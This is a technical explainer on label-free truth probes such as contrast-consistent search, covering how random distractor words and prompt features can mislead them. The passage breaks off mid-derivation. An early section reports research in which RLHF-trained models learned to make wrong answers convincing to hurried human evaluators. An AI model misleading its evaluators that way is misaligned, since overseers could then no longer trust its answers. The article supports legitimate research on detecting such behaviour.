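# Label-free truth probes that recover characters' opinions, stray words and prompt features

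## How a probe can be trained to find truth without labels

A label-free truth probe is a small classifier that learns, without seeing any correct answers, to sort statements into true and false using the numbers a language model computes internally. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its outputs are sometimes false even when the information needed for a true answer seems to be present inside it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for extracting that information, contrast-consistent search (CCS). The paper reported that CCS answered yes-no questions somewhat more accurately than the models did when asked directly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) made small changes to the wording of such questions.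 CCS and simpler methods of the same family then often recovered a stray word at the end of the text, or the opinion of a character named Alice, instead of the truth.

Both groups write about what a model "knows". Farquhar and colleagues use the word as shorthand for real-world information encoded in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They leave aside whether a model believes anything in the human sense.

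### Why do without labels

A classifier is usually trained on examples labeled with the right answers. For truth, those labels come from people, who make mistakes. Burns and colleagues worried that ordinary training passes those mistakes on. A model that imitates human text may learn common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for text that human raters like may learn to make errors the raters cannot detect.

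There is now some evidence for the second worry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against an automatic stand-in for human judges, which is how developers commonly use human feedback. On questions about long passages, the models became barely more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted as right, with three minutes per question, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. On programming problems, with ten minutes each, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points. Since the reference answers for the reading questions also came from people, who had no time limit, the experiment is evidence more against hurried human labels than against human labels in general.

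On some tasks, though, more time may not help. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave five annotators pairs of blog posts and asked which of the two a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time. A label-free method reached 80%, as high as the same model reached with correct labels. (That method works from the model's own predictions and involves no probe.)

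A separate reason to train without labels is that human labels record what people take to be true, and a probe trained on them may learn to reproduce those judgements. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) see the advantage of CCS as not assuming that the model's truth-values agree with the annotators'. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody currently has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

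Researchers still want label-free methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, where there would be no labels for training or for checking the results. Its probes for the newer Llama 3.1 models use the 2022 method almost unchanged.

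### From a film review to two lists of numbers

Suppose the text is a one-line film review, "I loved this movie." CCS first turns it into the question "Is the sentiment of this review positive or negative?" It then writes out the whole text twice, ending once with the answer "positive" and once with "negative". The two versions form a contrast pair, usually written x⁺ and x⁻. Training relies only on the fact that one version is true and the other false, without information about which is which. Any question with two mutually exclusive answers works, such as "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" and "No".

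Both versions then go through the language model, which splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In GPT-J, each list has 4,096 numbers. CCS keeps only the last token's activations at one chosen layer. It does not change the model's weights.

The choice of layer matters. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last one, while Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in their largest model, Chinchilla. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) added distracting text after the answer and found that CCS on GPT-J then did much better at earlier layers than at the last. He tentatively suggests that, at the last token, the last layer of a model like GPT-J should hold only what helps predict the next token, which may not include whether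 the preceding statement was true.

The probe itself is very simple. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here φ̃(x) is the list of activations after a correction explained below, θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns large positive sums into numbers near 1 and large negative sums into numbers near 0. The output p(x) is meant to be the probability that text x is true. The weights define one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. Many directions are possible, so what the probe detects depends on which one the training selects.

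The correction is called normalisation. The two halves of a contrast pair differ in truth, but they also differ in the far more obvious respect that one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". A probe could simply read off the answer word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues compute the average activations μ⁺ of all the halves that end in "positive" and the average μ⁻ of all those that end in "negative", and subtract each average from its own group:

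φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose an activation is 5 when the text ends in "positive" and −5 when it ends in "negative", and that it goes up by 1 if the text is true and down by 1 if it is false. The "positive" halves then have the value 6 when true and 4 when false. If good and bad reviews are equally common, the average for these halves is 5, and subtracting it leaves +1 for true and −1 for false. The "negative" halves have the values −4 and −6, and subtracting their average of −5 also leaves +1 and −1, so the result depends only on whether the text is true.

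If every review in the set is good, however, every "positive" half is true, the average is 6, and subtracting it leaves nothing. Normalisation therefore seems to need a roughly balanced set of answers, and one can only be sure of the balance by knowing the labels. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that every experiment in the original paper used balanced training sets, so the method may not be fully label-free. Results on newer models only partly match this arithmetic. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct solutions to school maths problems, performance fell significantly, as expected. When they trained only on incorrect solutions, to their surprise, it held up or even improved.

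Researchers also rescale the activations. Burns and colleagues divide the activations by a measure of their typical size, and Farquhar and colleagues divide them by their standard deviation. Rescaling matters less than the subtraction.

### The CCS loss, with numbers

Training means adjusting the probe's weights to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. For one contrast pair the CCS loss is

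[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term, the consistency term, penalises the probe when the two probabilities in a pair don't sum to 1. If a review is positive with probability 0.8, for example, it should be negative with probability 0.2. The right-hand term, the confidence term, is small only when the probe gives at least one half of the pair a probability near zero. The table shows five cases.

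| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a low loss because they nearly sum to one and are fairly decisive. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is consistent but useless, so the loss includes a confidence term to penalize it. With the confidence term alone, a probe could reach zero loss by calling both halves false, but the consistency term adds a penalty of 1 in that case.

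The probe in the fourth row always outputs 0.4, which gives the lowest loss of any constant output because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. A constant 0.6 would have a loss of 0.40. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this downward bias, so they extended the minimum to include 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 the same loss.

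Roger tested trained CCS probes on texts they had not seen and found that their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from always outputting 0.4. The probes often rated both halves of a pair true or both false, so their outputs are hard to treat as probabilities. Their accuracy was still high because the half with the right answer usually got the higher number.

To get a single answer out of a pair, CCS averages the two estimates it has of the probability that the answer is "positive":

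½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 the result is 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as "positive".

Training starts from random weights, and different starting points (seeds) can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Farquhar and colleagues trained from 50 seeds and reported all 50 probes. Their graphs therefore show cases in which some seeds lead to one feature and some to another, which reporting only one selected probe would hide.

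### Which side counts as true

The last row of the table is the first with its outputs swapped, and it has the same loss, even though the averaged answer moves from 0.85 to 0.15 and the film review goes from "positive" to "negative". Across a whole dataset, a probe that classifies every statement correctly can likewise have exactly the same loss as one that classifies every statement wrongly. CCS sorts the questions into two groups, and somebody still has to decide which group to call "true".

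Burns and colleagues used the test labels to make this decision in their evaluations, computing accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call it "truth-disambiguation". This uses very little label information, a single binary choice per test set, but reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. A probe that is right 30% of the time is reported as 70% accurate.

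In principle, the true group can be identified without labels. If the groups do follow truth, two statements A and B from different groups must be one true and one false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group in which the probe puts "A and B" is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix, noting that the model must be able to handle such compounds, but they did not use it for their accuracy figures. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still used labels, choosing the orientation that gives the better AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one.

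### Simpler methods, and what to compare them with

Burns and colleagues also tried using contrast pairs without CCS. They subtracted the normalised activations for one half of each pair from those for the other and looked for structure in the differences, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). The two halves are almost the same text, so once normalisation has removed the effect of the answer word, the difference between their activations should be closely related to truth.

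The simplest version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Here, each point is the difference for one pair. Pairs on one side of zero along that direction form one group, and pairs on the other side form the second. The original paper calls this CRC-TPC. Farquhar and colleagues also used k-means, which divides the differences into two clusters so that each point is as close as possible to the centre of its own cluster. Neither technique uses probabilities that sum to one. Neither identifies which group is "true", so researchers settle that in the same way as for CCS.

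A known weakness of PCA is that it relies on spread, which depends on scale. If you stretch a network's activations along one direction and shrink the weights that read from it to match, the network behaves exactly as before, but PCA may return a different direction. Burns and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, whatever the scale.

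Judging any of these methods requires a floor and a ceiling for accuracy. The floor should be above 50%, the accuracy of coin-flipping, because Roger showed that probes with random, untrained weights already reach very high accuracy. This is partly because the best-of-two rule turns every below-chance result into an above-chance one. CCS did better than the untrained probes, but not by a huge margin. The original CCS paper had not made this comparison. Farquhar and colleagues adopted the random probe as their floor.

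A probe trained with the correct labels on the same activations provides a ceiling for the accuracy of a label-free probe. If the supervised probe scores high, the activations contain the right answer in a form that a linear probe can extract. If the label-free probe still scores at chance, its training has found some other feature.

### The claims and results of 2022

Burns and colleagues made two claims about why this should work. The first was that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and few other features inside a language model are likely to follow that rule, so a search for a feature that does should tend to find truth. The second was that truth is salient, meaning it stands out in the activations and is easy to find.

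They tested six models, all old and small by present standards, on ten datasets that covered sentiment, news and encyclopaedia topics, inference from one sentence to another, story endings, yes-no questions about a passage and physical common sense. The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models are often biased towards one answer word, so they also ran a calibrated version, shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets and prompts.

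| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

In the main result, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 62.8% for prompting without calibration. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for more than half of CCS's lead over calibrated prompting, which averages a little under two points across the other four models. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as prompting's when the question was reworded.

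Other experiments tested whether the probe had learned something trivial. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, which suggests it hadn't just learned a quirk of one dataset's labels. In a test designed to make DeBERTa's outputs uninformative, CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the outputs. CCS also stayed accurate when a misleading preface made UnifiedQA's own answers less accurate.

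The evidence for salience was that CCS often needed very little data, sometimes a single contrast pair, and that PCA on the differences reached 70.1% accuracy, nearly as high as CCS. However, the small-data experiments trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and finding that prompt takes labels.

These results show that one can often sort questions into right and wrong from activations alone, which was far from obvious beforehand. They are weaker evidence for the claim about consistency, because a probe can match the correct answers without having found them through the rule about negations. Burns and colleagues wrote that in practice CCS just finds a direction with high accuracy, and they described their study of what that direction represents as preliminary. They also noted that the method needs a model that can evaluate whether a text is true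 and actually does so while reading it, and that they had not tested it on models that lie. The 2025 paper on blog posts and other tasks, which Burns co-wrote, describes the 2022 experiments as simple toy settings.

CCS's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Schouten and Bloem ran it on Llama-2-7B with 30 seeds per dataset, reading the activations at the answer word. Accuracy averaged 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews, but 54% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Reviews are a favourable case because their sentiment is probably their most conspicuous feature. Canavan and colleagues raise this as a general problem with the usual test sets, which often contain no feature more salient to the model than the correct answer.

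## Random words: probes that sort film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed"

The case for CCS is partly that few features besides truth would satisfy its consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself doesn't support this idea, because for any way of sorting a set of questions into two groups, some probe reproduces that sorting with a CCS loss of zero. To test whether training would find such a probe in practice, they added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half.

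### Any sorting can have zero loss

Let h be any rule that gives each question q the value 0 or 1. It could be 1 when a review is positive, or 1 when the review has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with these outputs:

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Putting the outputs h(q) and 1 − h(q) into the consistency term gives [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence term, min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², is also 0 because h(q) is either 0 or 1. The averaged answer is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q). The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss and sorts the questions exactly as h does. The proof assumes only that h takes the values 0 and 1.

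The table applies this to four invented reviews, each followed by one of the two words. One probe sorts the reviews by sentiment and the other by the word, with h = 1 for "Shed" and h = 0 for "Banana". Each cell gives p(x⁺) and then p(x⁻), where x⁺ is the version with the answer "positive".

| Review | Word | Sentiment probe | Word probe | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved this movie." | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
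| "A joy from start to finish." | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| "I wanted my money back." | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "The plot made no sense." | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The word probe labels the sentiment of two of the four reviews correctly, which is no better than chance, but its loss is as good as the sentiment probe's. There are 16 ways to sort four reviews into a positive and a negative group, and for each one there is a probe with zero loss. For a thousand reviews, there are 2^1000 ways, a number with 302 digits.

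The zero-loss word probe outputs 1 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and 0 for the other two combinations. This is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present, here the answer "negative" and the word "Shed". A probe that only detected "Shed" would get a penalty of 1 from the consistency term, because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word and the probe would output the same value for both. The sentiment probe has the same XOR structure, since it outputs 1 for a good review with the answer "positive" and for a bad review with the answer "negative".

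The theorem holds because the CCS loss is a sum of separate scores, one for each review's contrast pair. A probe can therefore switch its answers on any selection of reviews without raising the loss, as long as it stays confident and consistent within each pair.

### Changing a probe's answers without changing its loss

A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which covers probes with any outputs in between. Their proof starts with any probe p and any target sorting g. They keep p's outputs wherever its answer agrees with g, and replace both outputs with one minus their value wherever it disagrees. The new probe sorts the questions as g does and has the same loss as p.

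In symbols, the new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

where f(q) is the original probe's answer as a 0 or 1, and a ⊕ b stands for (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, a version of XOR that also works for numbers between 0 and 1. The bracket is 1 when the probe and the target disagree, and combining p(x) with 1 in this way gives 1 − p(x). When they agree, the bracket is 0 and p(x) stays as it is.

Take outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, which average to an answer of 0.85. Changing them to 0.1 and 0.8 moves the answer to 0.15. The two outputs used to sum to 1.1 and now sum to 0.9, so the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. With the original CCS loss, though, the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because of its downward bias. The theorem therefore uses the corrected, symmetric version:

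min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

Both before and after the change, the smallest of the four numbers is now 0.1 and the total loss is 0.02. All the experiments in the paper use this symmetric loss. The conclusion does not depend on the correction, however, because even under the original loss, swapping the two outputs of a pair reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged.

A low loss alone is therefore not evidence that a probe tracks truth, because for every probe that does, others with exactly the same loss track something else.

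### Existence is not discovery

Both theorems are about probes as mathematical functions, and CCS searches only among linear probes, which read off a single direction in the activations. A linear probe cannot work out an XOR of the answer and the final word by itself. It can only act as the word probe if the language model has already computed that combination and holds it in its activations. The same is true of the sentiment probe, which needs the model to have worked out whether the answer fits the review. For a rule such as an even number of letters, there may be nothing suitable to read. (If there are fewer training examples than activations, a linear probe can often fit even a random sorting of those examples, but the fit would not carry over to new reviews.)

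A linear probe may be unable to express a given sorting, and even if it can, training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They say that the resulting probe depends on inductive biases, meaning a training procedure's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. These biases can depend on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model, and the researchers know of no robust argument that any of them favours truth.

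The theorems thus undercut the argument that the loss picks out truth by design. Language models might still happen to represent truth and little else of the required kind, in which case a linear probe would have few other features to find, whatever the loss permits. Only experiments can show whether the activations are like this.

### The set-up

In every experiment in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues compare a default prompt, the same as or similar to one used in 2022, with a modified prompt that differs only in its text. They collect activations for each prompt and apply the same five methods, with 50 seeds each: CCS, PCA on pair differences, k-means, a random probe and logistic regression. The random probe is untrained and serves as the floor. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier to correct labels, serves as the supervised ceiling.

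The questions come from three of the ten datasets in the original CCS paper. IMDb consists of film reviews, BoolQ of yes-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia of encyclopaedia-style texts, each paired with two possible topics. The researchers left out the other seven for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them. Excluding datasets on which CCS was already weak favours the method.

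They used three models. Chinchilla-70B is a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. T5-11B has 11 billion weights and was one of the six models in the original paper. T5-FLAN-XXL is T5-11B after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. For the two T5 models, the probes read the output of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input text. For Chinchilla, the probes read layer 30, though other layers often gave similar results.

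Burns and colleagues originally used about nine wordings per dataset. Farquhar and colleagues used one, after checking that using several made no major difference. They balanced the two labels, dropped pairs in which either text was longer than 512 tokens, and trained each CCS probe for 1,000 passes over the data.

In the random-word experiment, the default prompt shows a film review followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive", or "negative" in the other half of the pair. The modified prompt adds a full stop and one more word. A random half of the reviews get "Banana" and the rest get "Shed", with the same word in both versions of each review. The word is unrelated to the sentiment, so a probe that sorts the reviews perfectly by word will get the sentiment right about half the time.

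### What the probes found

With the default prompts, all three label-free methods classified sentiment accurately on Chinchilla, as in the original paper. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Farquhar and colleagues present most of these results as plots, so the table gives numbers only where their text does. Ground-truth accuracy means accuracy on sentiment, and distractor accuracy means how often a probe's answer matches the extra word.

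| Method | Ground truth, default prompt | Ground truth, with extra word | Distractor, with extra word |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on pair differences | High | 50% | High |
| k-means | High | 50% | High |
| CCS | High | 50% | Two peaks, with many seeds at 100% |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | High | High | Not trained to find it |

Under the best-of-two scoring rule, accuracy on sentiment could not have been lower than this.

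Unlike the other two methods, CCS had seeds that split into two groups. Many of the 50 matched "Banana" and "Shed" perfectly, and the rest had lower accuracy. Accuracy on sentiment was at chance, so the seeds that did not track the word seem not to have tracked sentiment either. What they found is unclear, but one possibility is a mixture of the two features. A probe that is right about sentiment after "Banana" and wrong after "Shed" would score 50% on both measures.

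The activations still contained the sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the pair differences along the three directions of greatest variation, the points fell mainly into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group, with a fainter division by sentiment. Logistic regression with correct labels could also still classify the reviews, but they measured its accuracy on its training examples, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well even if the labels are arbitrary. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) reduced this concern in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They repeated the experiment with other random words on the model Mistral-7B, set aside 30% of the data for testing, and found accuracies of 94% for the supervised probe, 53% for CCS and 51% for PCA.

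These methods can find the word, even though it is the same in both halves of a pair, because normalisation does not remove it. As the next section explains, subtracting the averages removes the answer word but not the combination of the answer with "Banana" or "Shed".

The probes use the activations at the last token, which belongs to the answer in the default prompt and to the stray word in the modified one. Some of the drop in accuracy on sentiment could come from this change in position. Text after the answer had already made CCS less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J. Adding the same word to every review would show how much of the drop the change in position explains. The change would not explain why PCA and k-means sorted the reviews so well by word.

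### Where truth still won

The result varied across the nine combinations of model and dataset. The next table lists what the label-free methods found on each one when the prompts included the extra word.

| Model | Dataset | Feature found |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | IMDb | The word |
| Chinchilla-70B | BoolQ | Roughly as on IMDb |
| Chinchilla-70B | DBpedia | The correct answer with PCA and k-means; either one with CCS, depending on the seed |
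| T5-11B | IMDb and BoolQ | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy |
| T5-11B | DBpedia | Neither, with all results near chance |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | All three | The correct answer more often than in the other models; sometimes the word with CCS |

BoolQ is weaker evidence than IMDb because the label-free methods were not very accurate on it with Chinchilla even under the default prompt, so the stray word had less accuracy to reduce. On DBpedia, the label-free probes for T5-11B found neither the stray word nor the answer, although logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the answer is present in those activations but not salient enough for label-free methods to pick up. However, the logistic regression score is again training accuracy, which makes it less certain that the activations contain the answer.

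Chinchilla's results on DBpedia are the most informative exception. Its activations varied most along a direction that separated correct from incorrect choices, and second most along one that separated "Banana" from "Shed". PCA uses only the top direction, so it found the correct answer. CCS found the correct answer from some seeds and the word from others. The paper's summary, that these methods track the most prominent feature in the activations, describes PCA well, almost by definition, but is too simple for CCS, which sometimes found the less prominent feature.

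The stray words affected probes on T5-FLAN-XXL less than probes on the model it was built from. Farquhar and colleagues think that instruction tuning may have made its activations more robust, so that label-free methods can still recover the answer. Training a model to answer questions could plausibly make the answer more prominent, but this remains a guess because the experiment included only one instruction-tuned model. Even on that model, some CCS seeds found the stray word.

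### Distractors that nobody planted

Real datasets don't end each question with "Banana" or "Shed", and Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a drastic feature is unlikely to occur in practice. Their later experiments use more natural ones. The random-word experiment shows that these methods can pick out a feature unrelated to the question even when the right answer is available in the same activations. It doesn't show how often that happens with ordinary text.

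Schouten and Bloem found what looks like a natural case in COPA, one of the datasets in the original CCS paper. Each COPA question describes an event and asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. CCS averaged 59% accuracy over 30 seeds, with a best of 68%, when applied to Llama-2-7B's activations at the answer word. To see why, they replaced CCS's step-by-step training with a direct calculation that returns a ranked list of directions, starting with the one along which the two halves of each pair most strongly take opposite values.

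On COPA the top direction was right only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme values and found that it separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones. In a question about a man cutting into a long line, "I confronted him" had a value of 2.3 and "I smiled at him" had −2.9. In another, about a host who served dinner to guests, "His guests went hungry" had 3.2 and the option in which the guests were gracious had −2.3. Confronting the man is the plausible option in the first question, but the guests going hungry is the implausible one in the second, so a probe that sorts by pleasantness gets one of them wrong. The second direction agreed with the correct answers 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS seed.

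Nobody planted this distractor, and it is not obvious from reading the questions. It was identified by inspecting examples, which is less secure than the test against sentiment labels in the random-word experiment, and the finding covers only one dataset and one fairly small model. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that only absurd additions to the text can cause the problem. Canavan and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which a dataset contains a feature that people can't detect but that is more salient to the model than truth. The experimenters knew what to measure with "Banana" and "Shed", but someone using CCS on an unfamiliar dataset would see only a confident and consistent probe.

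### Would choosing the best seed have helped?

Another objection is that Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss, so a fair test of their method should arguably do the same. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds because they wanted to know how robust the methods were overall.

The choice would have made little difference in the main experiment, because sentiment accuracy on Chinchilla's film reviews was at chance and there was no good probe to pick. PCA avoids the problem with starting points because it finds essentially the same top direction every time, but that direction also sorted the reviews by the random word.

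The objection is stronger where seeds disagreed, as on DBpedia with Chinchilla and in T5-FLAN-XXL. If the seeds that found the correct answer also had the lowest loss, the original procedure would have discarded the others, and CCS would look considerably better. The second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a word probe with equally low loss exists. The probes that training produces are linear and may well differ in loss. Comparing the losses of the two groups of seeds would settle this, but the published plots show accuracy, not loss.

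Schouten and Bloem offer some indirect evidence, because their direct calculation has no random starting point and so no seeds to choose from. Its accuracy almost exactly matched that of CCS where CCS varied little across seeds, and fell between the worst and best CCS results where CCS varied widely. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% across seeds when it read the answer word, with a median of 86%, and the calculation gave 82%. On the similar RTE dataset, CCS ranged from 46% to 61% and the calculation gave 50%.

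The datasets with erratic results were also the ones on which more than one direction took clearly opposite values in the two halves of a pair. A wide spread across seeds can thus be a warning that the data contain more than one feature for a probe to find, and keeping only the best seed hides that spread. The selection rule also selects the most confident and consistent probe, which for reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed" could easily be the one that classifies by the word.

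## Why the most prominent difference wins

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubted that CCS could produce the random-word result, because its consistency term penalises a probe that merely detects "Banana" in both halves of a pair. Marks could imagine PCA and k-means picking up some trace of the word, but not CCS, which is trained to avoid that penalty.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe detects the XOR of the added word and the answer word, as the zero-loss word probe of Farquhar and colleagues does. The probe can do this only if the language model's activations already contain the XOR and normalisation doesn't remove it. Marks thought it absurd that a model would compute this XOR and ran experiments to disprove Shah's claim, but concluded from them that Shah was right.

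### A toy model

A made-up example shows why normalisation doesn't help. Let t be +1 if the text ends in the answer "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". Let s be +1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, and let w be +1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". With this coding, XOR becomes multiplication, because the product of two features is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match. So ts represents truth, since it is +1 when the answer fits the review, and tw is the combination of answer and added word that Shah described.

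Now suppose the activations for a text are

φ = A·t·e₁ + B·w·e₂ + C·tw·e₃ + D·ts·e₄

where e₁ to e₄ are four directions at right angles to one another, and A, B, C and D are the strengths of the four features. (A separate term for the sentiment s would behave just like the term for w.)

Normalisation subtracts the average of each half. If the words and sentiments are balanced, the average of the "positive" halves is A·e₁ and the average of the "negative" halves is −A·e₁. Subtracting them leaves

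φ̃(x⁺) = B·w·e₂ + C·w·e₃ + D·s·e₄

φ̃(x⁻) = B·w·e₂ − C·w·e₃ − D·s·e₄

The answer word has gone, as intended. Taking the difference between the two halves then removes the e₂ term, because the added word is the same in both:

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2C·w·e₃ + 2D·s·e₄

Both remaining terms started as XORs with the answer word. One now separates the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, and the other separates the reviews by sentiment. The next table gives the pair differences, as positions along e₃ and e₄, for two choices of strengths.

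| Review | Added word | Difference if C = 3, D = 1 | Difference if C = 1, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Shed | (6, 2) | (2, 6) |
| Good | Banana | (−6, 2) | (−2, 6) |
| Bad | Shed | (6, −2) | (2, −6) |
| Bad | Banana | (−6, −2) | (−2, −6) |

With C = 3 and D = 1, the variance is 36 along e₃ and 4 along e₄. PCA picks e₃, so it sorts the reviews perfectly by word and gets the sentiment right half the time. With the two values swapped, PCA picks e₄ and gets every sentiment right. K-means makes the same choice. In the first case, splitting by word leaves every point at a distance of 2 from its cluster's centre, while splitting by sentiment leaves it at a distance of 6. In Chinchilla, film reviews behaved like the first case and DBpedia texts like the second.

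A supervised probe would score 100% on sentiment whether D was 1 or 3, because it can give e₃ zero weight. But PCA's result depends only on which strength is larger. Without noise, C = 1.1 and D = 1 would produce a probe that sorts entirely by word, just as C = 3 does, so a slight change in wording could in principle reverse the result. In real data, noise and chance correlations between word and sentiment would make the switch less abrupt.

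The toy model leaves out rescaling by the standard deviation. If each feature had its own activation, rescaling would make C and D equal, and PCA would have no single top component. In real networks, a feature usually involves many activations and each activation is involved in many features, so rescaling each activation separately changes the features' strengths without making them equal.

Giving truth a single direction is another simplification. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that, for most datasets, more than 20 probes at right angles to one another are about as accurate as the CCS probe. To the extent that these directions carry the same signal, they add up to one stronger direction, and D is its strength.

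### Some XOR component is almost unavoidable

The toy model simply assumes that C is not zero, which was the part Marks found hard to accept. The assumption is weaker than it looks. Average the activations over many reviews for each of the four combinations of answer and added word. One can always write the four averages as

m(t, w) = m₀ + t·a + w·b + tw·c

because four averages determine four unknown lists of numbers, m₀, a, b and c. The list c, which plays the role of C·e₃, is a quarter of

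[m(+1, +1) − m(+1, −1)] − [m(−1, +1) − m(−1, −1)]

This is zero only if replacing "Banana" with "Shed" changes the average activations by exactly the same amount after "positive" as after "negative". Language models process text through many non-linear steps, so an exact match would be a coincidence. We still need to explain why c was large enough, compared with the truth signal and the variation between reviews, for PCA to find it.

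By the same reasoning, the PCA result is evidence of an XOR component in Chinchilla, because once normalisation has removed the overall effect of the answer, pair differences can differ systematically between "Banana" and "Shed" only if c is not zero. Shah also mentioned plots, not included in the paper, that show the three features along separate directions. Shah did not remember whether they came from the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts or from another experiment with a distractor.

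Shah pointed out that more normalisation of the same general kind would not fix this, because truth is also an XOR with the answer word. Removing every such combination would also remove the feature that CCS is meant to find. A correction would have to remove tw and keep ts, which means identifying the "Banana" and "Shed" texts as separate groups. Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation attempts this by finding groups in the activations and normalising within each.

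### The variance of a difference

The AI researcher Scott Emmons used algebra, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose, to show that PCA on pair differences does not entirely ignore consistency. The method is often described as ignoring it because nothing in the method refers to probabilities or negations.

Choose any direction and let u be the position of the normalised "positive" half along it and v the position of the "negative" half. PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance of u − v. By the standard rule for the variance of a difference,

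Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2Cov(u, v)

Writing E for an average over all pairs, this becomes

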